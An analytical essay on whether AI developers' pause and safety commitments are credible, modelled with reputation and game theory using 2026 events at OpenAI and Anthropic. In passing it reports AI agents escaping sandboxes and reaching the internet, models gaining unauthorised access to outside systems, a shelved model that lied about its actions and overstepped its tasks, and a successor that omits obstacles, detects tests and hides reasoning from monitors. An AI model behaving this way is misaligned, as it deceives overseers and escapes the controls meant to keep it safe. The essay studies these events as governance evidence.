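OpenAI's pause in advanced AI training lasted 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, this time with no internet access.

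A developer with security flaws like these would have stopped even if it cared only about its own assets, because a model that can escape can damage the company's systems, attack its customers, or give a rival the chance to steal something. The eleven-day pause was also a small loss, since most of the work could resume where it had stopped.

Outsiders could check part of the story. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

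OpenAI also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. This may reveal more about the company than the pause does, because each notice risked a complaint or a lawsuit, and an opportunistic firm would prefer to stay quiet about incidents that the affected organisations had missed. Even an opportunistic firm, though, would have disclosed incidents that those organisations could discover from their own logs or that the law required it to report. Outsiders don't know how many of the notices concerned such incidents.

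### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those two points.

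The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, called OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had commercial value. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Journal's story, reports that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding work without help. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products.

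OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, but it is harder to say which promise this kept. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model is *able* to do, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The closest thing to a prior promise was OpenAI's August statement that it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

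OpenAI also had plenty left to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the news, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It went on to sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model from the same generation as the shelved one. Infobae reported that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $10 for GPT-6 Astra. Many customers could therefore still buy an upgrade, although those who needed the most capable model had to wait.

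Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, scrapping it delayed OpenAI's next flagship by only two and a half to seven weeks.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of what such a delay can cost. *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel) reports that its annualised revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. A developer growing at that pace that lost a month of growth and never caught up would earn $10 billion less over the next year. If only a tenth of the growth depended on the delayed model, it would lose $1 billion. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so even the larger loss would be less than 1 percent of the company's value. As with the stakes on *Golden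 Balls*, a developer may consider the loss small even if outsiders consider it enormous.

An opportunist might have made the same choice for the sake of the product. Companies don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work, and after the summer's breaches, another rogue agent could have harmed OpenAI far more than a late upgrade. But customers like a model that works without constant supervision, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this. An unscrupulous developer could have released it with a warning.

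The replacement weakens the case. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter counterpart were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, though leaving out an obstacle can be milder than lying about an action. Because OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than the unreleased GPT-6.1. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most of its other alignment tests.

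Those tests may also have become easier to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could meet a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed without being any safer. OpenAI published these findings itself, which counts in its favour because an opportunistic firm would have been tempted to omit them.

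Invented probabilities show how the two decisions might combine. Suppose a committed developer would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with probability 0.9 and an opportunist with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a reputation of 0.30 to 0.39. Suppose also that a committed developer would have released GPT-6.2 Astra with its reporting fault with probability 0.4 and an opportunist with probability 0.8. This ratio is 0.5, which lowers the reputation to 0.24, below where it started. Someone who thought the fault minor would choose closer probabilities for the second decision and finish above 0.30. The example shows only that judging a decision to withhold a model requires looking at what the developer released next.

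### Anthropic before and after its share sale

Anthropic said in August that it had no need to pause, but on 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, in this case because someone had given them internet access by mistake.

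An opportunistic firm would also stop tests that kept ending in break-ins. Halting evaluations is an odd sacrifice, because it may prevent an accident but leave the developer less able to tell whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic gave up something more useful to it by pausing the training environments, but it did not publish a figure for the loss that outsiders could check.

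The company then made several commitments that would be harder to reverse. On 19 November it sold shares to the public, and its value reached $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors.

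In CSET's terms, Anthropic has tied its hands, but the commitment is reversible. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority of the shareholders' votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, according to The Korea Times. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust's control.

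Anthropic has also taken on obligations that make a pause more expensive. Goel reports that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity and must make many of those payments even if demand falls short. A pause would cut some of its revenue while leaving most of the payments due. The contracts therefore increase the temptation in premise 4, whatever Anthropic intended when it signed them. If it paused for long anyway, outsiders would have better reason to believe that it had given up a great deal.

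The company warned investors in its prospectus that it might fail to identify which capabilities require restriction. A company that sells shares can be sued over risks it doesn't disclose, so an honest developer and an opportunist would both include this warning.

After the listing, Anthropic postponed the general release of its new frontier models. Amodei called the delay costly, but investors welcomed it. The company had made no binding promise to do this alone, although Amodei had been urging the industry to slow down since September. The METR researchers working inside the company could tell outsiders whether its stated reasons match what they have seen, which nobody could do for the earlier pauses.

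### The computing power OpenAI promised

The clearest expensive promise on record is one that OpenAI reportedly didn't keep. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. A developer would struggle to fake this kind of commitment for long, because chips given to the team can't be used to train or run products.

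Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team.

Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. It can also point out that the four years run until July 2027, and that the promise never set a yearly amount or defined alignment work. Because the promise is so vague, nobody outside the company can check whether it is being kept. By 2026, OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 total would be a much smaller share of what it owns.

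If the reports are right, the case is more informative than any report published on time, because keeping the commitment required a real sacrifice, which OpenAI didn't make. A committed developer might also have misjudged how many chips it would need after ChatGPT's success, so the case doesn't prove that OpenAI is an opportunist. But a committed developer would have had good reason to explain the shortfall publicly.

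### The cases side by side

None of these cases combines a specific prior promise, a large known cost, no obvious selfish motive and an outside check.

| Case | Prior promise | Cost | Would an opportunist do the same? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Yes | Mostly low | Yes, if people are watching | Scorecards based on public documents |
| ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Moderate and recurring | Probably | Partial |
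| Restricted Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None specific | Lost sales, amount unknown | Possibly | Partners could test the model |
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, but it may not be why OpenAI paused | Two weeks of some training, plus monitoring | Probably, after the breach | Little on the pause itself |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training, August | None specific | Several weeks of some work | Probably | Little |
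| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, but vague | 11 days of its most advanced work | Probably | Weaknesses confirmed, fixes unverified |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Only general | A flagship up to seven weeks late | Possibly | None on the decision |
| Anthropic's delay after listing | None binding | Unknown, partly offset by the share price | Possibly | METR staff inside the company |
| OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge | Yes | High | No | Former staff say OpenAI did not keep it |

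OpenAI's three decisions in August and September weren't independent tests, so an observer shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios. The same executives made all three within about two months, after the same breach and under the same public scrutiny. If those pressures explain one decision, they probably explain much of the other two.

The table also leaves out decisions that nobody announced. Developers have a strong reason to publicize holding back a model, but usually not to disclose that they went ahead after an internal argument. Outsiders therefore hear about a larger share of the cases where a developer stopped than of those where it considered stopping but went ahead.

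## Whether a pause decision fits the models

Premise 1 treats a developer as one actor with a lasting type. A real developer has a chief executive, a board, investors and thousands of employees, who may want different things. Even a record that included unannounced decisions would be evidence about the people who made them, some of whom may have left by the time a model crosses a pause threshold.

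### Records that outlast their makers

Take the developer whose reputation rose from 0.30 to 0.68 when it kept one costly promise. Suppose that each year there is a 20 percent chance that new people take control, and that newcomers are committed with the original probability of 0.30. If outsiders can't see these changes, the developer's reputation after *n* years is

0.30 + 0.8ⁿ × (0.68 − 0.30).

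The reputation earned by a sacrifice falls to 0.49 after three years and 0.42 after five. A developer whose easily kept promises had raised its reputation only to 0.31 has almost nothing to lose from turnover. Turnover is therefore a reason to give less weight to an old sacrifice, but not to give more weight to punctual reports. Bad records fade too, so a developer whose reputation fell to zero when it broke a promise that was hard to keep would be back at 0.15 after three years.

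Outsiders can usually see who runs a named company, though, so they need to discount its record only when control changes. At Anthropic they would get plenty of warning. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, and the share then loses its power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run the company after that. He thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not especially to AI safety.

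Some of a company's reputation may also belong to one person. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the company's risks.

A pause decision also involves different people from a safety report. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it. Readers can learn something from punctual reports about the staff who write them, but much less about the people who would decide on a pause.

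Requiring extra approvals makes a pause more likely if the people giving them think independently. Suppose the board and the trust would each approve a bad decision 80 percent of the time. Both would approve it 64 percent of the time if their judgements were independent, and 80 percent if they always agreed. The trust can choose most of the board, so the figure may be closer to 80 percent.

Incentives can change even if nobody leaves. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. When it filed to sell shares in October 2026, media reports put its possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, at least 375 times as much, according to International Business Times. If people have breaking points, as the sellers in Pei's model do, a founder who would have stopped in 2023 might go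 ahead now without having changed as a person.

### A disaster that would hurt the developer too

Premise 4 weighs the temptation against the future value of trust, but a developer could also lose from the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. If going ahead raises the chance of disaster by *q*, and the disaster would cost the developer *H*, an opportunist keeps its promise when

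temptation ≤ V + qH.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion would lose $10 billion by pausing, and a disaster would destroy it. Even if *V* were zero, the company would pause whenever going ahead raised the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. An increase of one percentage point would mean an expected loss of $20 billion, twice the loss from pausing. This is a serious objection to premise 4, because the company doesn't need a conscience or any concern for its reputation to pause.

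But the same company would go ahead if the added risk were 0.4 percentage points, or one chance in 250, because it counts only its own loss. International Business Times reports that Anthropic has warned that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so other people would bear the rest. Executives who also value their own lives would accept less risk than this calculation suggests, if they believed the danger was real.

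Competition weakens the objection further. In a hypothetical market, five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each can gain $15 billion by going ahead. Each one that goes ahead adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy all five. The table shows one developer's position in billions of dollars, excluding the value of trust.

| Who goes ahead | Its gain | Its expected loss from disaster | Net result |
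|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| The other four | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| All five | 15 | 50 | −35 |

Each developer is $5 billion better off if it goes ahead, whatever the others do. But when all five go ahead, each ends up $35 billion worse off than if they had all stopped. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and it arises even though every developer fully counts its own share of the harm.

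Anthropic has made a similar argument publicly. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

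Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that protecting models against state-backed attackers could require a pause of several years, and that this would be a bad idea for Anthropic on the merits unless the whole industry behaved similarly. He also doubted that a lone pause would persuade governments to act. His concern was that developers may spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, and a company that stopped during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. But he allowed that pausing alone to sound the alarm could one day be the best option.

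Critics reply that developers help create the political climate they complain about. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wanted Anthropic to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. GovAI argued more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation.

### Larger companies and decisive leads

A growing company has more customers to lose, so its commercial reputation becomes more valuable. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But the gain from releasing its next model also grows with its customer base. As with the darknet market operator, an observer can't tell from size alone whether the reputation or the gain is worth more.

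Anthropic's computing commitments affect how long it could afford to pause. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power under its agreements with SpaceXAI from December 2026, whether or not it pauses. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough for about 42 months of those payments if it had no other costs. Its other commitments are much larger, and he estimates that its computing commitments total about $800 billion. A pause of a few months still looks expensive but survivable, unless a rival uses the time to take the market.

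That fear could be strongest at the threshold Anthropic's safety policy sets for the automation of AI research, one of the dangers the policy covers. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central business plan is to have its models build better models, and the prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that took both documents seriously would find it hardest to pause at this threshold, because stopping there would seem most likely to make it lose the whole competition.

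Anthropic hasn't claimed that the winner of that competition could do without trust. But if its leaders came to believe this, *V* would fall, as it did for the garage owner who could buy the only other garage in town. A developer far ahead would also have less to fear from rivals, so it would lose less by pausing. A large lead could therefore make a pause either more or less likely.

Large decisions also attract more scrutiny than small ones. If a developer openly broke a promise to pause, journalists, employees and legislators would notice, and the developer would lose more trust than by filing a report late. But critics need a clear promise to point to. GovAI argues that releasing a model after reporting unacceptable risks would cause less outcry than breaking a pledge to pause. A developer can therefore reduce future scrutiny by removing the pledge first.

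### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models, as quoted by PC Gamer. The policy always had an exception based on what other developers did, and GovAI traces how that exception grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was close to a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to press its case for regulation with the American government.

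Until Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals fell short. Under the new version, it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them in certain circumstances. Its existing protections stayed in place.

Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found danger thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, and Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required also seemed impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

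In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had met its existing standard alone and "at reasonable costs", but might not be able to do so at higher levels. This fits the argument about easily kept commitments, but an honest company would find the same thing if the later safeguards really were out of reach.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the policy's intended spirit. An opportunistic firm might well have preferred it, because fewer people would have noticed.

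Karnofsky's post also gave as a reason that pressures were distorting the company's assessment of risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs. The old promise gave even well-meaning staff a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed it, which connects the pledge to the general and his informant. If the new policy removes this pressure, Anthropic's reports may become more truthful, although its promise to stop becomes weaker.

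On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing looks suspicious, but crossing the old threshold would have obliged the company to write a detailed case about its models' risks, not to pause. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

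Anthropic has since adjusted the new threshold twice. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives less cause to expect sudden acceleration. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, and far fewer outsiders would notice them than would notice the deletion of a pledge.

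Other amendments tightened the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also made clear that it remained free to pause in situations its commitments didn't cover, and by July the policy said it "would strongly consider" doing so. An opportunistic company could write this as easily as a sincere one.

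### Defection, honesty or neither

Karnofsky used the phrase "binding ourselves to the mast" for what the old policy had seemed to promise. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One commenter on the post reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did this. He argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

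Others had never relied on the pledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, commented on a copy of thezvi's essay that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. GovAI admitted it had already doubted Anthropic would pause.

Under these models, whether Anthropic defected depends on the person affected. In a trust game, defection means exploiting someone who has already relied on a promise. A borrower who tells the lender, before taking a loan, that he won't repay it hasn't cheated anyone. So Anthropic did not defect against a customer who signed up in March 2026 and could read the new policy first. An engineer who had joined in 2024 because of the pledge could leave, but she couldn't recover the two years she had worked. For her, the amendment works much like a default. The public is in a worse position than either,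 since it bears the risk whether or not it trusted the company.

In Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's model, a firm is honest if it does what it announces, so openly amending a promise doesn't damage its reputation for honesty. GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. It thought Anthropic would do better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and later use the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the risks it was adding.

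Dropping a pledge to stop can hurt a developer's reputation for stopping even if observers don't change their estimate of its type, because they learn that it doesn't intend to be bound to stop alone. Suppose an observer gives a developer a 0.30 chance of being the committed type, and thinks that a committed developer would drop its pledge with probability 0.3 and an opportunist with probability 0.6. If the developer drops the pledge, her estimate falls to 0.18. If the collective-action argument persuades her that either type would drop it, her estimate stays at 0.30. Karnofsky had supported exceptions of this kind since 2023, so the amendment may have revealed the company's intentions more than it changed them.

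Openly amending a pledge is honest, and it is a defection only against people who have already relied on the pledge. It can still defeat the purpose of a pause commitment, because an opportunistic firm facing a large temptation will choose whichever option loses it less. If breaking the pledge would lose the firm $20 billion in future trust and amending it first would lose only $4 billion, the pledge won't stop a firm that stands to gain more than $4 billion by not pausing.

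A long notice period would help. If amendments took effect only after a year, a developer that reached a threshold in the meantime would still be bound by the old promise. Under version 3.0, the board must approve a change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period. Karnofsky would object that a delay also locks in rules that turn out to be bad for safety. A developer could partly meet that objection by applying the delay only to amendments that weaken its promises.

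### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow their commitments to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

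| Developer | What it promises by default | How rivals can change this | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its existing level of protection | It will delay models if it has a clear lead, or to match rivals that all have strong safeguards | Anthropic judges the evidence about rivals |
| OpenAI | Safeguards set by its own thresholds | It may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Public notice, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
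| Google DeepMind | Safeguards it recommends to the industry | It may not adopt them if others don't | No comparable procedure |

OpenAI's clause is the most specific about what the company must do before it relaxes a safeguard. It also requires the company to keep its standards ahead of the rival's, which limits how far they can fall. If two developers followed this rule, neither could use the other as an excuse to adopt the lowest standards. Outsiders can hold Google DeepMind to much less under its wording.

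Anthropic's commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The requirement ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment therefore applies when a delay would lose the least ground to rivals, though the lost sales could still be large.

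A second commitment applies only when *all* competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which is a hard condition to meet. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. OpenAI's exception is too easy to trigger, because it takes only one careless rival. If each of five rivals has an independent 20 percent chance of being that careless, the chance that the exception becomes available is 67 percent.

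Conditional promises can nevertheless work where unconditional ones would fail. In the example of the five developers, each gained by going ahead whatever the others did. If each knew that its own release would cause the other four to go ahead, it would expect to lose $35 billion by releasing and nothing by stopping, so even an opportunist would stop. But the developers must be able to see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

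### What a fine would change

A legal penalty adds another cost to breaking a promise. If a developer expects a fine of *F* with probability *π*, an opportunist keeps its promise when

temptation ≤ V + qH + πF.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of that year, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter brought in $20 billion, the largest possible fine on Anthropic in 2027 would be about $1.6 billion. That alone would hardly deter a developer that expected to lose $10 billion by pausing. Because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover, it also lags behind what a fast-growing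 company could gain by not pausing.

A modest penalty could still deter a developer that already fears a disaster. Each of the five developers in the example was only $5 billion better off going ahead, so an expected fine above that amount would stop all of them. Even if punishment were certain, the 3 percent limit would allow a $5 billion fine only for a developer with annual turnover of at least about $167 billion.

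The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Suppose that would remove a quarter of the $15 billion gain, or $3.75 billion. That loss and a $1.5 billion fine would together be just enough to deter the developer. If the developer thought it had an even chance of being caught, the expected penalty would fall to about $2.6 billion, and the developer would go ahead. Unlike a lone promise, a law that applies to every developer also gives each of them less reason to fear that a rival will proceed.

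The EU penalizes breaches of the duties in the Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, so it can penalize a broken pause pledge only if breaking it also breaches one of those duties. California's Senate Bill 53 is tied more directly to a developer's own published framework. But its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes breaking a promise slightly more expensive but still allows a developer to amend it openly, which gives an opportunist another reason to amend the promise before acting against it.

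The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so *F* is zero. Its signatories agreed to work with outside auditors, who could make a breach easier to see, and a developer caught that way might lose more trust. But the accord would not penalize an opportunist for going ahead if it stood to gain more than it would lose in trust.
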